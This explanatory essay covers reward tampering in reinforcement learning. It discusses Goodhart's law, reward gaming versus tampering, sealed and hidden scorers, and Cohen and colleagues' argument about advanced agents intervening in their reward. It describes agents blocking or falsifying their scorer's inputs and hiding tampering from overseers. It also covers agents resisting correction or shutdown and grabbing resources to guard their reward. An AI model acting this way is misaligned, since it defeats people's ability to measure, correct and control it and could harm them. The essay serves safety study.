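# Why an agent rewarded by a score has a reason to tamper with the scorer

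## Scores, proxies and two ways of cheating

Reward tampering occurs when an artificial agent raises its score by interfering with whatever produces the score, instead of doing the work its designers wanted the score to reflect. The problem arises in reinforcement learning, a family of training methods in which a program acts, receives a number (the *reward*, or score) indicating how well it has done, and adjusts itself so that later actions earn higher numbers. Researchers train game-playing programs, robots and language models this way. In every case people want some result in the world, but the program receives only a number, which can be high even when the result hasn't been achieved.

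An *agent* is a system that chooses its actions according to what it expects them to lead to. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a paper that set out practical research problems such as side effects and cheating on rewards, repeatedly uses the example of a cleaning robot. Suppose such a robot works in an office at night. Its designers want a clean office, which is the *intended outcome*. A camera on the robot photographs the floor. A program, the *reward function*, takes off one point for each mess in the picture, so a spotless picture scores zero, the best possible result. The score then travels through a channel, such as a wire or a location in computer memory, to the part of the robot that learns. The program's rule comes from people, either the engineers who wrote it or, if the program learned it from examples, the office workers whose ratings supplied them. The camera, program,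 channel and people make up the *scorer*.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, give this chain a mathematical form. Stripped to essentials it reads

score = R(O(S)),

where S is the state of the world (the office, dirt included), O turns that state into an observation (the picture), and R is the reward function, which turns the observation into a number. The designers hope that the robot will raise the score by changing S for the better. But the number at the end carries no record of how it came about. A robot that sweeps the floor and a robot that shuts its eyes both collect a perfect zero.

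The designers want to reward the robot for a clean office, but no sensor measures cleanliness directly. The camera shows only part of a room at a time, and dirt lies behind cabinets. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* says that, in theory, there is always some reward function, defined over everything the agent has done and observed, that is equivalent to the true objective. In practice, that function often involves such complicated long-term dependencies that nobody can use it. Designers therefore use a *proxy objective*, a measurable stand-in for the intended outcome.

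Even with a perfect view of the world, people struggle to state what they want exactly enough for a program. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the agent flipped the block upside down, which raised that face without stacking the blocks. A fuller rule would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face and the block to sit squarely on the blue one. Designers can easily forget one such condition. They can instead train a reward function on human judgements, since people often find it easier to recognise a good result than to define one. But the trained function is still a proxy, with errors wherever the judgements were wrong or the training generalised badly.

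### Goodhart's law

A proxy usually looks sound when the designers choose it, because it has tracked the intended outcome so far. In another example from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a designer notices that the robot cleans more on nights when it uses more bleach, and makes bleach consumption the score. The robot may then use more bleach than it needs, or pour it down the drain.

This is an instance of *Goodhart's law*. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In its popular version, the law says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways this can happen in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. They write G for the goal and M for the metric that stands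 in for it.

*Regressional* Goodhart requires only an imprecise metric, M = G + noise. Picking the cases with the highest M also favours those with lucky noise, so M tends to overstate their true value. If goal and noise are independent and both normally distributed around zero with the same spread, a case that measures 4 has an average true value of only 2. *Robust Delegation*, an essay by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players by height alone and is disappointed in this way. The metric is still worth using here, since a higher M still means a higher expected G.

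*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection pushes M to values at which the old relationship no longer holds. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a wind gauge may read too low at speeds above those it was designed for, and its readings in that range no longer predict damage as they did at lower speeds. The problem may also be in the model, when someone fits a simple curve to ordinary cases and then relies on it far outside them.

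*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone changes the metric by some means other than advancing the goal. People carry umbrellas when it rains, but carrying an umbrella does not make it rain. Manheim and Garrabrant call the simplest version "metric manipulation", as when a teacher changes the grades in the gradebook although the pupils have learned nothing more.

*Adversarial* Goodhart involves a second party with its own aims. The usual example, which may be legend, is the bounty that British authorities in India offered for dead cobras. People bred cobras, killed them and collected the money.

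In the regressional and extremal forms, the measure was flawed from the start, and selecting for high scores exposes the flaw without anyone interfering with the measure. The causal form includes interference, but it also covers other cases. The robot that pours bleach down the drain is a causal case because it acts on a cause of its score without cleaning anything, but the meter that records its bleach consumption still works correctly. Only metric manipulation, as with the doctored grade book, interferes with the measure itself.

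The adversarial form names a culprit more than a mechanism, since an adversary can exploit any of the other three. Manheim and Garrabrant remark in a footnote that the teacher who alters grades is a causal case if the teacher is the one using the metric to steer, and a different case if the teacher is an agent whom someone else is steering. An agent in reinforcement learning is in the second position. In their model of the cobra bounty, the incentive adds the authority's metric to whatever the agent already wanted:

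new goal = old goal + M.

The limiting case is an agent that pursues only its score and has no old goal. Any way of raising M then serves the agent, whether or not it works through G. Demski and Garrabrant leave open whether an attack on the source of the score is one of the four forms or a fifth.

Most experiments from before 2025 concern the faulty measure. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports the effect across a wide range of simulated environments. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) covers trained reward functions. It leaves out the adversarial form because its models were not powerful enough to actively manipulate the proxy, and it warns that its results might not hold for models that were.

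### Gaming the rule and tampering with the scorer

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) draws this distinction for agents with a reward function. In *reward gaming*, the agent exploits a mistake in the reward function that gives high reward to behaviour nobody wanted. In *reward tampering*, it interferes with the process that computes the reward. In the formula above, a gaming agent looks for a state S that the rule overrates and leaves R and O alone. A tampering agent changes the process so that the same S yields a higher reward. It can do this through the rule, the rule's inputs, or the people whose feedback shapes the rule.

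Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, illustrate each kind of cheating with a video game. The gaming example is the boat race CoastRunners, originally described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Human players try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing, and trained an agent on it. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to when they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, rammed others and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. The agent earned these points within the rules of the game, and the mistake was in using them to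 measure how well it raced.

The example of tampering comes from Super Mario World, where a bug lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. An agent that discovered the sequence could in principle use it to raise its score directly, without collecting a coin or finishing a level. The bug is real, but its use by a learning agent was hypothetical when these researchers wrote about it. Leike and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that the existing examples of tampering were somewhat contrived, but less contrived examples involving language models have since appeared.

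The difference matters most when someone tries to fix the problem. Rewarding the boat for finishing the race would have removed its reason to circle, but no rule about coins and levels, however well written, constrains an agent that can overwrite the score the rule produces. Leike and colleagues hold that a better reward function can in principle cure gaming, while tampering may instead require stronger protection for the software and hardware that compute the reward, and for the feedback that trains the reward function. But they say that whether gaming can be overcome in practice is possibly the greatest weakness of their approach.

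Some cases are hard to classify as either gaming the reward function or tampering. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that was learning a grasping task from human judgements. It moved its hand between the camera and the object, so that it looked to the person watching as if it was holding the object. They list this under errors in human feedback, and discuss tampering separately. On that view, the agent gamed a reward function that had learned from mistaken judgements. But one could equally say that the agent blocked the evaluator's view with its hand, and so interfered with the evidence behind the score.

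Both descriptions fit because the line depends on what one counts as the scorer. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues discuss the similar case of an agent that holds a picture up in front of its own camera. The camera still shows whatever is in front of it, so if S means the entire physical state, picture included, then O is unchanged and the agent has only moved to an unusual S. But the relationship between what the camera shows and the features that matter for the task has changed. They therefore say that an agent tampers with its input when it changes how those features show up in the reward function's input, beyond the range of variation that the designers intended. A robot can turn its head and stay within that range, but taping a photograph of a clean floor over its lens goes beyond it. They add that input tampering, by this definition, is also a kind of gaming, because an unaltered rule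 scores its input wrongly.

The usual mathematical model of an agent's task, the Markov decision process, contains states, actions and rewards, but it doesn't identify any part of the world as "the reward function". Everitt and colleagues conclude that one cannot tell from such a model alone whether an agent has tampered with its reward rule. A person first has to specify which part of the environment is the implemented reward function and what the agent may properly do to it.

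So the robot that shuts its eyes is gaming if the scorer is only the program that counts messes, and tampering if the scorer includes the camera. The wider definition is more useful because it draws attention to the camera, which is the part that needs work. A designer who changes only the program can make it deduct points for a black picture, but the robot may then spend the night facing a clean wall.

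### The vocabulary

The literature has several overlapping names for gaming and tampering. *Reward hacking*, the broadest in common use, covers both. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) treats tampering as a special case, and a textbook-style overview, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), still applies the term to any exploited loophole, including a robot that triggers a sensor without completing its task. *Reward corruption*, from a 2017 paper by Everitt and others, means much the same thing.

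The term *specification gaming* causes more confusion because it sounds like reward gaming but covers more. Krakovna and colleagues define it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, and they list avoiding reward tampering as one of the challenges in solving it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, by contrast, explicitly exclude gaming a reward function from what they call tampering, although their category of input tampering overlaps with such gaming.

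*Wireheading*, the loosest of these names, alludes to wires in the brain. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats with an electrode in what came to be called the brain's pleasure centre would keep pressing a button to stimulate it. According to Everitt and colleagues, the rats forgot to eat and sleep. Doctors have seen similar effects in human patients with implanted electrodes. Food and rest ordinarily bring pleasure through the senses, but the electrode delivered the signal directly. Writers on AI borrowed the word for an agent that seizes its own reward signal. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* uses it for an agent that tampers with the sensor that counts its score in a board game, and Demski and Garrabrant use it for one that takes control of the button humans use to reward it. Others apply it to every kind of reward tampering.

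## The sealed box: why an unbreakable scorer does not settle the goal

One obvious defence against an agent that tampers with its scorer is to build a scorer that nothing can tamper with. Suppose engineers put the program that counts messes for the office-cleaning robot in a box that nobody can open, alter or destroy. A cable carries the camera's picture into the box. A screen on the front of the box shows the score, and a reader clipped to the screen passes the number to the part of the robot that learns.

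If C stands for the path from the screen to the robot, the number that the robot receives is

score received = C(R(O(S))),

where S, O and R stand for the office, the camera and the program, as before. The walls of the box protect R. The robot can't rewrite the program so that every picture earns a perfect score, and it can't swap the program for an easier one. Whatever rule the engineers sealed in will stay there, along with any mistakes they made in writing it.

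O and C are outside the box. Suppose there are seven messes on the floor, so the correct reading is −7. If the robot turns its camera to a bare wall, the box receives a picture with no messes and prints 0. If the robot instead leaves the camera alone and sticks a label marked 0 over the screen, the box still prints −7, but the reader passes on 0. In both cases the box is undamaged and works as its makers intended.

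Thicker walls would not help, because the scorer needs openings to receive information about the world and to send its result to the agent. Engineers could extend the seal over the screen, the reader and the robot's learning program, which would close off C. The input is harder to protect. The camera has to face an office where the robot is free to move things, so even if the camera's case is unbreakable, the robot can change what it photographs by putting things in front of it.

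### The magic box

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) starts from a more generous thought experiment. Michael Cohen, then a doctoral student at Oxford, explains it in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1, which is always a correct measure of how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. Nobody can fool this box with a photograph of a clean floor, and its rule contains no mistakes, so any remaining problem must arise between the box and the agent.

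The designers point a camera at the number on the box, run a program that recognises printed digits, and feed the result to the agent as its reward. They can't give the agent a model of its surroundings, as they could for chess, because nobody has a program that simulates the real world. So the agent learns from experience how its actions change the number, and picks the actions it expects to raise the number.

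Replacing the score with an instruction such as "make the world better" would require a procedure for choosing actions that does what the sentence means. Cohen sees no clear way to turn a typed sentence into such a procedure, though he doesn't rule one out. Language models now act on typed instructions, but their developers train them to do so partly with scores, as Cohen says of ChatGPT, so their obedience still depends on a scoring process.

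Once the agent has a record of past rewards, it can ask what they depended on. The *distal hypothesis* is that the reward equals the number on the box, and the *proximal hypothesis* is that it equals the number the camera sees. "Distal" means farther from the agent and "proximal" means nearer to it. Cohen takes the words from the problem of distal content, a puzzle in philosophy about why a thought is about an object in the world rather than the nearer stimulus that triggers the thought.

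An agent that acts on the distal hypothesis will try to improve the world, since nothing else raises the number on the box. One that acts on the proximal hypothesis can also raise its reward by changing what the camera sees.

The agent's past experience can't tell it which hypothesis is right, because the camera has only ever looked at the box. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, makes this exact:

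odds after the data = odds before the data × P(data | distal) / P(data | proximal).

Each P is the probability, under one hypothesis, of the rewards the agent received. Both hypotheses predict every reward equally well, so the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same, however many rewards the agent receives.

Suppose the box shows 0.4 and the agent puts a sheet of paper with a large 1 on it between the box and the camera. The camera then records the 1 instead of the box's number.

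| Situation | Box shows | Camera sees | Distal prediction | Proximal prediction | Reward received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Sheet in the way | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |

The agent receives 1, which refutes the distal hypothesis. The test could only have come out this way, because the agent's program treats whatever arrives from the camera as reward. Hypotheses about causes nearer to the agent can fail in the same way. If the digit-recognition program misreads a 3 as an 8, the agent receives 8 and learns that its reward depends on the program's output rather than on what the camera saw.

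One could rescue the distal hypothesis by adding an exception, so that the reward equals the number on the box unless something blocks the view. This version correctly predicts the result of the test, but it doesn't make the agent any safer. An agent that seeks as much reward as possible and knows that blocking the view brings more of it has a reason to block the view. A person in the same position might dismiss the 1 as a false reading. To do that, the agent would have to treat rewards as evidence about something else it is trying to bring about.

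In the abstract of their 2022 paper, Cohen and colleagues also cover that kind of agent. They describe an idealised agent whose observations inform it about its goal, and argue that it can never distinguish the message from what the message refers to. People send a large reward to indicate that something in the world satisfies them, and the agent has to work out what. It may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them, and "no observation can refute that". Any further reward people send to correct the mistake is consistent with the same conclusion, because they are again sending a reward.

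Cohen dislikes the term *specification gaming* for this reason. He thinks it suggests that more careful designers could have specified the reward correctly, as they could have in the boat race. In the magic box example, the designers chose the right thing to measure. But the reward has to reach the agent by some physical route, and an agent that acts in the physical world may be able to tamper with that route.

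Arbital's *Environmental goals*, an article from an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of designers who want an apricot on a plate. They intend that putting a real one there should be the only effective way for the agent to get the sensory input that counts as reward, but a sufficiently capable agent would have other ways of producing the same input. The article therefore holds that goals defined as simple functions of an agent's direct inputs, including a reward button, won't carry over to very advanced agents. It offers a toy problem for studying this, which it describes as untested.

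### What the argument assumes about the agent

Most existing programs do not reason about where their reward comes from, and Cohen does not claim that they do. His argument concerns very advanced agents, and he states his assumptions about them in the Hear This Idea interview.

Cohen first assumes that such an agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person would. In support, he asks the listener to imagine an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty rounds of each. To do well, it has to spend the first few rounds of each game guessing what earns points and testing its guesses, then use what it has learned in the remaining rounds. An agent that does a single narrow task can succeed without such reasoning, but Cohen thinks many economically valuable tasks resemble the series of games, because the agent has to find out what to do as it goes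 along.

The example doesn't fully support the argument. A player of unfamiliar games has to work out which events in the game earn points, but not whether the points come from the game or from the display that shows them. In most games, knowing this wouldn't help it. The distinction becomes relevant only when the agent understands cameras, screens and computers, and can do something to them. An agent that can run errands in the physical world, or administer a computer network, plausibly meets both conditions.

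Cohen also assumes that the agent plans rationally under uncertainty, so it tests its hypotheses only when the information is worth having. If it considers one hypothesis a billion times more likely than the other and cares only about its next five rewards, a test is a waste of time. It should run the test if it will be acting for much longer, finds the hypotheses comparably plausible and can test them with little effort.

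The agent doesn't need an interest in information to try the sheet of paper. Holding it in front of the camera leaves the reward at 0.4 if the distal hypothesis is true and raises it to 1 if the proximal one is. An agent that gives the proximal hypothesis a probability p therefore expects to gain 0.6 × p at each step, less the effort of holding up the sheet. At p = 0.1 that is 0.06 a step, or 15 percent more than its current reward. This calculation leaves out what people would do on seeing the sheet, and Cohen and colleagues need further assumptions about effort and opposition to conclude that such an agent would compete with humanity for energy.

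But some agents would not run the test. Cohen says he has designed one that violates the assumption about rational planning, though he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it. He also describes a pessimistic agent, which keeps many models of the world that have predicted its experience fairly well and judges each plan by the worst forecast. If the collection is large enough, then for any act the agent has never tried, at least one model predicts a low reward. Holding up a sheet of paper for the first time is such an act, so the agent would leave the camera alone and never find out which hypothesis was true.

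An agent can also learn the answer by accident. A cleaner may walk between the box and the camera, or a reflection may change a digit. The agent's record then contains a reward that differs from the number on the box, and an agent that studies its record can see what happened. Designers who rely on the agent's lack of curiosity therefore also have to prevent such accidents.

Developers often train an agent with rewards and then deploy it in a fixed form that receives none. Such an agent could hold up the sheet, but it wouldn't learn what reward the sheet would have earned, so its behaviour would depend on what it had learned in training. Cohen discusses this in terms of *goal misgeneralisation*, a known kind of failure in which an agent learns the wrong lesson from training examples that fit several lessons. In one example, a game character is trained with rewards for reaching a star that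 is always at the right-hand edge of the screen. If the star is later placed on the left, the character may still run to the right.

He doubts that agents that receive no reward while in use can do all the work people will want from them. An agent that has to learn during a task what people want must treat some observation as information about what they want, such as a score on a screen or a user saying "perfect, that's great". The agent can interfere with that observation, just as it could with the camera's view of the box. This reply applies to assistants that adjust to feedback as they work, but not to a fixed system with one well-defined job. Whether networks trained on scores become agents of this kind is a separate dispute.

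### Could the agent start with the intended reading, or learn it?

Past rewards don't change the odds, so before any test the odds are still the ones the agent started with. Cohen assumes that the agent does not start with an overwhelming preference for the distal hypothesis. In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, a short article for a general audience in The Conversation, he and Hutter put this condition as the agent lacking "strong innate convictions" about minor details of the world.

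Initial odds of this sort usually depend on simplicity. Algorithmic information theory measures how complex something is by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A standard rule in that field halves a hypothesis's initial weight for each extra bit needed to write it down. If the proximal hypothesis needs k more bits than the distal one, the initial odds are 2^k to 1 in favour of the distal one. A difference of about 30 bits, less than it takes to store four letters of plain text, gives odds of a billion to one. Small differences in complexity can therefore decide which hypothesis the agent favours.

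In chess they favour the designers. "I get a reward when I win" is a short hypothesis. The proximal alternative is longer because it has to describe a planet with a computer on it that simulates a game of chess and gives reward when it registers a win. Cohen expects a rational chess-playing agent to give this alternative so little weight that it never uses a move to test it, and it is hard to see which move could test it.

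The advantage shrinks as the agent takes on a wider range of tasks. An agent that works with computers and cameras already has detailed models of them, so the hypothesis that its reward comes from a camera adds only a little to them. Designers probably have more influence over this assumption than over the others, since they choose the tasks and the route the reward travels.

The agent also has to keep preferring the distal hypothesis as it learns. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, discuss AIXI, Hutter's idealised learner, which considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and is therefore far too demanding to run. One of those hypotheses is that the reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. Because this is true, it is likely to end up dominating AIXI's beliefs. Designers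 who want AIXI to hold the intended reading therefore need it to be wrong about how its reward reaches it.

Their own proposal, called BoMAI for "boxed myopic artificial intelligence", does not require this. The agent's computer is in a sealed room with a human operator, who gives the rewards. The episode ends when the operator leaves the room, and the agent cares only about reward within the current episode. Its actions can therefore affect the outside world only after it has received all the rewards it cares about. The agent's initial weights on models of the world also take into account how much memory each model needs. Under a formal assumption about those models, which they examine empirically, Cohen and his co-authors prove that the agent eventually learns that no change to the outside world will affect its reward.

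BoMAI is as impractical to run as AIXI, and sealing the room does not make the agent honest. Cohen acknowledged to Hear This Idea that the agent could still manipulate the operator into rewarding false statements. He considers that bad but not disastrous, because the harm is limited to the operator. The room encloses both the agent and the scorer, which limits what the agent can gain by acting on the outside world. If only the scorer were sealed, the agent would still have access to the scorer's input and perhaps its output.

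Designers could also try to teach the agent the difference. One of the podcast's hosts suggests holding paper in front of the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that these cases don't count. The designers would need a signal for this, such as a button that means "this is not your reward". Cohen replies that the agent can build the button into the proximal hypothesis, so that the reward is what the camera sees as long as nobody presses the button. This makes the proximal hypothesis a little longer and leaves the distal one unchanged. He thinks that enough such additions might make the proximal hypothesis so complicated that the agent would disregard it, and he would like someone to investigate whether that is feasible.

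The difficulty with this plan is that each exception makes the camera hypothesis longer but adds nothing to another proximal hypothesis, which is that the reward is whatever number finally reaches the learning program. Buttons and special cases all take effect before that point. If the designers go further and type in the box's true number by hand whenever a sheet covers the camera, they refute the camera hypothesis. But the agent has now seen that typing determines its reward, and the hypothesis that the reward is whatever the scorer delivers, corrections included, still fits every example.

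The designers can deliver a reward only through the scorer, so the reading in which the goal is the score itself will fit every training example. At best, the intended reading will fit them equally well. That may be enough if the agent starts out considering the intended reading much more likely and never gets a chance to test one reading against the other. It gives no assurance about an agent that does get the chance.

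The remaining option is to write the distal reading into the agent's design. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proposes an agent that uses its reward signal as evidence about a *utility function*, a rule that assigns a value to each outcome. The agent tries to maximise that function instead of the signal. It still needs a constraint on its actions to remove the incentive to seize the signal. Everitt and Hutter define this constraint in terms of the agent's own beliefs, so the designers don't have to list the actions it forbids.

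An agent like this could treat the 1 on the sheet of paper as a bad measurement. But the designers have to choose which utility functions it considers. If one of those functions assigns value to the arrival of the signal, the evidence will support it just as strongly as it supports the function the designers intended. To prevent this, the designers have to recognise such functions and exclude them at the start.

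### Hiding the scorer from the agent

An agent that knows nothing about its scorer may be unable to tamper with it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggests "adversarial blinding", which trains a model to be blind to certain variables and might prevent an agent from understanding how its reward is generated. The paper also suggests a sandbox, a closed computing environment that would isolate the agent from its reward signal.

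People had tried a simple form of separation decades earlier. Yampolskiy, in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014), describes Eurisko, a program that Doug Lenat developed in the late 1970s to make discoveries by revising its own rules. Eurisko kept track of which rules had contributed to good results. One rule only searched for highly rated rules and listed itself as having helped propose them, so it earned credit for almost anything that went well. Lenat responded by separating the code that judged results from the code that Eurisko could modify.

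Yampolskiy expects that hiding a reward function, encrypting it or building it into hardware will work for systems less capable than people. He thinks these measures may backfire with much more capable systems, for three reasons. A system without access to its reward function may be less capable than one with access, which gives developers a motive to grant it. The system may also break through the security measures or get someone else to do so. And if it discovers that its designers have restricted it, it may try to influence them.

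A simpler objection also applies to weaker agents. An agent can run the paper test without knowing what is inside the box. It only needs to know that its reward changed when it put something in front of the camera. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward function is already hidden in this sense, because the agent receives numbers and not the code that computes them. The boat in CoastRunners learned to circle from its points alone.

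An agent can learn a good deal from its scores by acting and comparing the results. Suppose the robot can reach a thousand objects in the office, and its score depends on the position of exactly one of them, perhaps a mirror that the camera looks into. The robot moves half of the objects and watches the score. If the score changes, the mirror is in that half, and if not, it is in the other. The robot then repeats the test on half of the remaining group. After ten tests it has found the mirror, because 2^10 is 1,024, without knowing what a mirror is for or why the score depends on this one.

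The robot can't learn in this way about parts of the scorer that its actions never affect. The chess player is relatively safe because none of its moves affects the computer that declares the winner. An agent also can't work out its designers' purpose from its scores, because any purpose that produced the same rule would lead to the same scores. Hiding the scorer therefore withholds information that would help an agent do what its designers meant, while the agent can still discover by trial and error what raises its score.

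Garcia (2024), in *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose*, tries to turn ignorance into an advantage. The proposal is an *oblivious agent*, which has a hidden utility function and loses points for learning about it. In simplified notation, its total utility is

u = h(s) − k,

where h(s) is the hidden function's score for a state s of the world, and k is a penalty that grows with the agent's knowledge of h. The agent can submit a state to h and get a score back, but it can neither inspect h nor change it. Once the agent has chosen an action, it forgets the score that led to the choice. It also can't delete anything from its memory, so it can't learn about h and afterwards wipe out the knowledge to escape the penalty.

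The designers correct the agent when it misbehaves, and it learns something about h from each correction. To avoid the penalty, the agent has to avoid corrections, which requires a good model of what the designers would object to. Garcia argues that a sufficiently intelligent agent will therefore act as the designers intend, whatever h contains, even if h is unrelated to their wishes.

Suppose the hidden function gives 10 to a state the agent can reach by cheating and 6 to the state the designers want. If the designers are certain to notice and correct the cheating, a penalty k of more than 4 makes honesty the better choice. If the chance of correction is q, cheating is worth 10 − qk on average, so qk must exceed 4. The penalty then has to be more than 8 if the chance of correction is one in two, and more than 400 if it is one in a hundred.

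Garcia observes that some penalty will suffice as long as the agent isn't certain of getting away with it. But the designers have to set the penalty without knowing how good the agent will become at concealment. A heavier penalty also gives the agent more reason to lower q, which it can do by behaving well or by hiding what it does from the designers. In effect, the absence of correction becomes a new score, and it is as ambiguous as the number on the magic box, because the designers may be content or may not have noticed a problem.

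It is also hard to guarantee that the agent stays ignorant. Garcia concedes that the agent could infer the hidden function from its own past actions, and relies on the penalty to deter it. An agent that remembers choosing one plan over another knows which of the two h ranks higher, even though it has forgotten both scores. Setting k also requires a second scorer to measure how much the agent knows, and the agent would have a reason to make that scorer read low.

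The proposal has no experimental support. Garcia wrote in 2024 that no agent yet modelled other minds well enough to test it, and that it was unclear whether the design could apply to language models. He also accepted that an oblivious agent's best strategy might be to change what people intend, and left that problem to future work.

Designers could instead hide the score as well as the rule that produces it. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* studies agents that never perceive their true reward. Such an agent can use its own estimate of the reward without changing its expected utility. But this substitution does not preserve *Bayesian regret*, which measures how far the agent falls short of one that knew its true environment from the start, so the theory has to deal with the unseen reward directly.

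An agent that never receives the number cannot use a sheet of paper to raise it. But the agent must then estimate the reward from its other observations, and it can do so only if its designers have told it how those observations relate to what they value. The designers of a magic-box agent would have to give it an account of what makes the world good, which the box was meant to make unnecessary.

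## When tampering pays: cost, chance of success and planning horizon

An agent that can tamper with its scorer may still earn more reward by doing its task. Tampering takes time the agent could have spent earning reward honestly, and it can fail. Whether tampering earns more reward also depends on the agent's *planning horizon*, the number of future steps whose reward it counts when choosing an action.

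Suppose an agent earns 0.7 a step, out of a possible 1.0, by doing its work. To tamper with the scorer, it has to stop working for 10 steps, which earn nothing. If the attempt succeeds, it earns 1.0 at every step after that. If the attempt fails, it earns nothing more. Over a horizon of H steps, honest work brings in 0.7 × H. Tampering with a chance of success p brings in p × (H − 10) on average, so it pays when

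p > 0.7H / (H − 10).

Over 100 steps, honest work earns 70 and successful tampering earns 90, so tampering has the higher expected reward if its chance of success exceeds 70/90, or about 78 percent. Over 20 steps, honest work earns 14 and even successful tampering earns only 10, so tampering is worse whatever its chance of success. Tampering can earn more than honest work only if the agent plans at least 34 steps ahead. As the horizon grows, the ten steps lost to tampering matter less and the required chance of success falls towards 70 percent.

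If engineers make the reward function impossible to alter, the agent can still falsify the function's inputs, which takes 15 steps.

| Planning horizon | Chance of success needed (10 steps) | Chance of success needed (15 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | never pays | never pays |
| 50 steps | 87.5% | never pays |
| 100 steps | 77.8% | 82.4% |
| 1,000 steps | 70.7% | 71.1% |

The unbreakable rule fully deters an agent that looks 50 steps ahead. At 100 steps it raises the threshold by less than five percentage points, and at 1,000 steps by less than half a point. The extra preparation doesn't grow with the horizon, so an agent that looks further ahead has more steps of higher reward to make up for it. Designers gain more against such an agent by lowering its chance of success.

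### What the calculation leaves out

The example assumes a harsh consequence for failure. If people instead let the agent return to work after a failed attempt, the agent gives up only the 7 points it would have earned during the preparation. A successful attempt gains it an extra 0.3 points at each of the 90 steps that follow, or 27 points. Over 100 steps, tampering then raises the agent's expected score if the chance of success is above 7/27, about 26 percent. Over 1,000 steps, the chance only has to be above 2.4 percent. If people notice a failed attempt, their response can therefore matter much more than how long the attempt takes.

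The example also assumes that success lasts. If people discover the tampering 60 steps after it succeeds and switch the agent off, the agent collects at most 60 points, fewer than the 70 it could have earned by working. An agent that plans for this has a reason to hide the tampering or to stop people from undoing it.

Many agents have no sharp horizon and instead *discount* the future, multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t for some γ below 1. If such an agent works indefinitely, tampering pays only if p > 0.7/γ^10. At γ = 0.99 this threshold is about 77 percent, and at γ = 0.95 it exceeds 100 percent, so tampering never pays.

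The agent has to estimate p itself, and its estimate may be wrong. A program that learns purely by trial and error has no estimate until it has taken ten unrewarded steps in the right order by chance, which may never happen. The calculation applies to an agent that can work out the plan in advance, or one whose training happened to include a successful attempt.

### Guarding the signal

In the magic box example, an advanced agent had a reason to try tampering because it could not tell from its past rewards what they depended on. To get from there to a conflict with humanity, Cohen and colleagues also assume that the agent gives up little by testing whether tampering works, compared with what it could gain, that tampering is possible for an agent with enough ways to act on the world, and that a much more capable agent can probably overcome people who oppose it. In the calculation, these assumptions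 shorten the preparation and push p towards 1, so the agent gets more reward by tampering over all but the shortest horizons.

Cohen and his colleagues conclude that the agent would go on using resources after it had control of its reward. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a public account of the research, gives the example of an agent that receives reward when its camera detects a smiling person. The agent glues a photograph of a smiling person to the camera, then acts to protect its reward, perhaps by eliminating anyone who might remove the photograph. Cohen says such an agent can always use more energy to make its sensors more secure, and always will. It would even use an extraordinary amount of energy to guard against the remote possibility of a comet hitting the sensors. It would outcompete people for energy and leave them none for growing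 food.

An agent that values only reward might never stop using energy to protect it. Suppose the agent counts a million future steps at 1.0 each, and there is a 1 percent chance that something will soon cut off its reward for good. The expected loss is 10,000 points. Halving the risk saves 5,000 points, and halving it again saves 2,500. After twenty halvings, another saves less than 0.01 points, but the agent still has a reason to continue because it gains slightly and has no other use for the energy.

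The argument fails where protecting the reward creates new risks. Machinery can break down, and people who lose their energy supply will fight back. An agent whose reward is already 99 percent secure should not start a fight that it has a 5 percent chance of losing. The argument therefore depends heavily on the assumption that the agent is far more capable than its opponents, since an agent of roughly human ability might do better to leave people alone or keep working for them. The planning horizon also matters, because a comet is irrelevant to an agent that counts its reward for only an hour. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, an essay that builds on the paper, Cohen therefore uses the term "dangerous AI" only for very advanced agents that plan over the long term with a learned model of the real world and meet all the paper's assumptions.

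### Capped and yes-or-no rewards

A ceiling on the reward weakens the motive to tamper but doesn't remove it. Without a ceiling, tampering that could set the score to 1,000 a step would raise the expected total over 100 steps even if its chance of success were below one in a thousand. The agent in the calculation had a ceiling of 1.0, and tampering could still raise its expected total. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) also use rewards between 0 and 1 in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, and they argue that an ordinary agent able to seize control of its reward would do so to receive the maximum for the rest of its lifetime.

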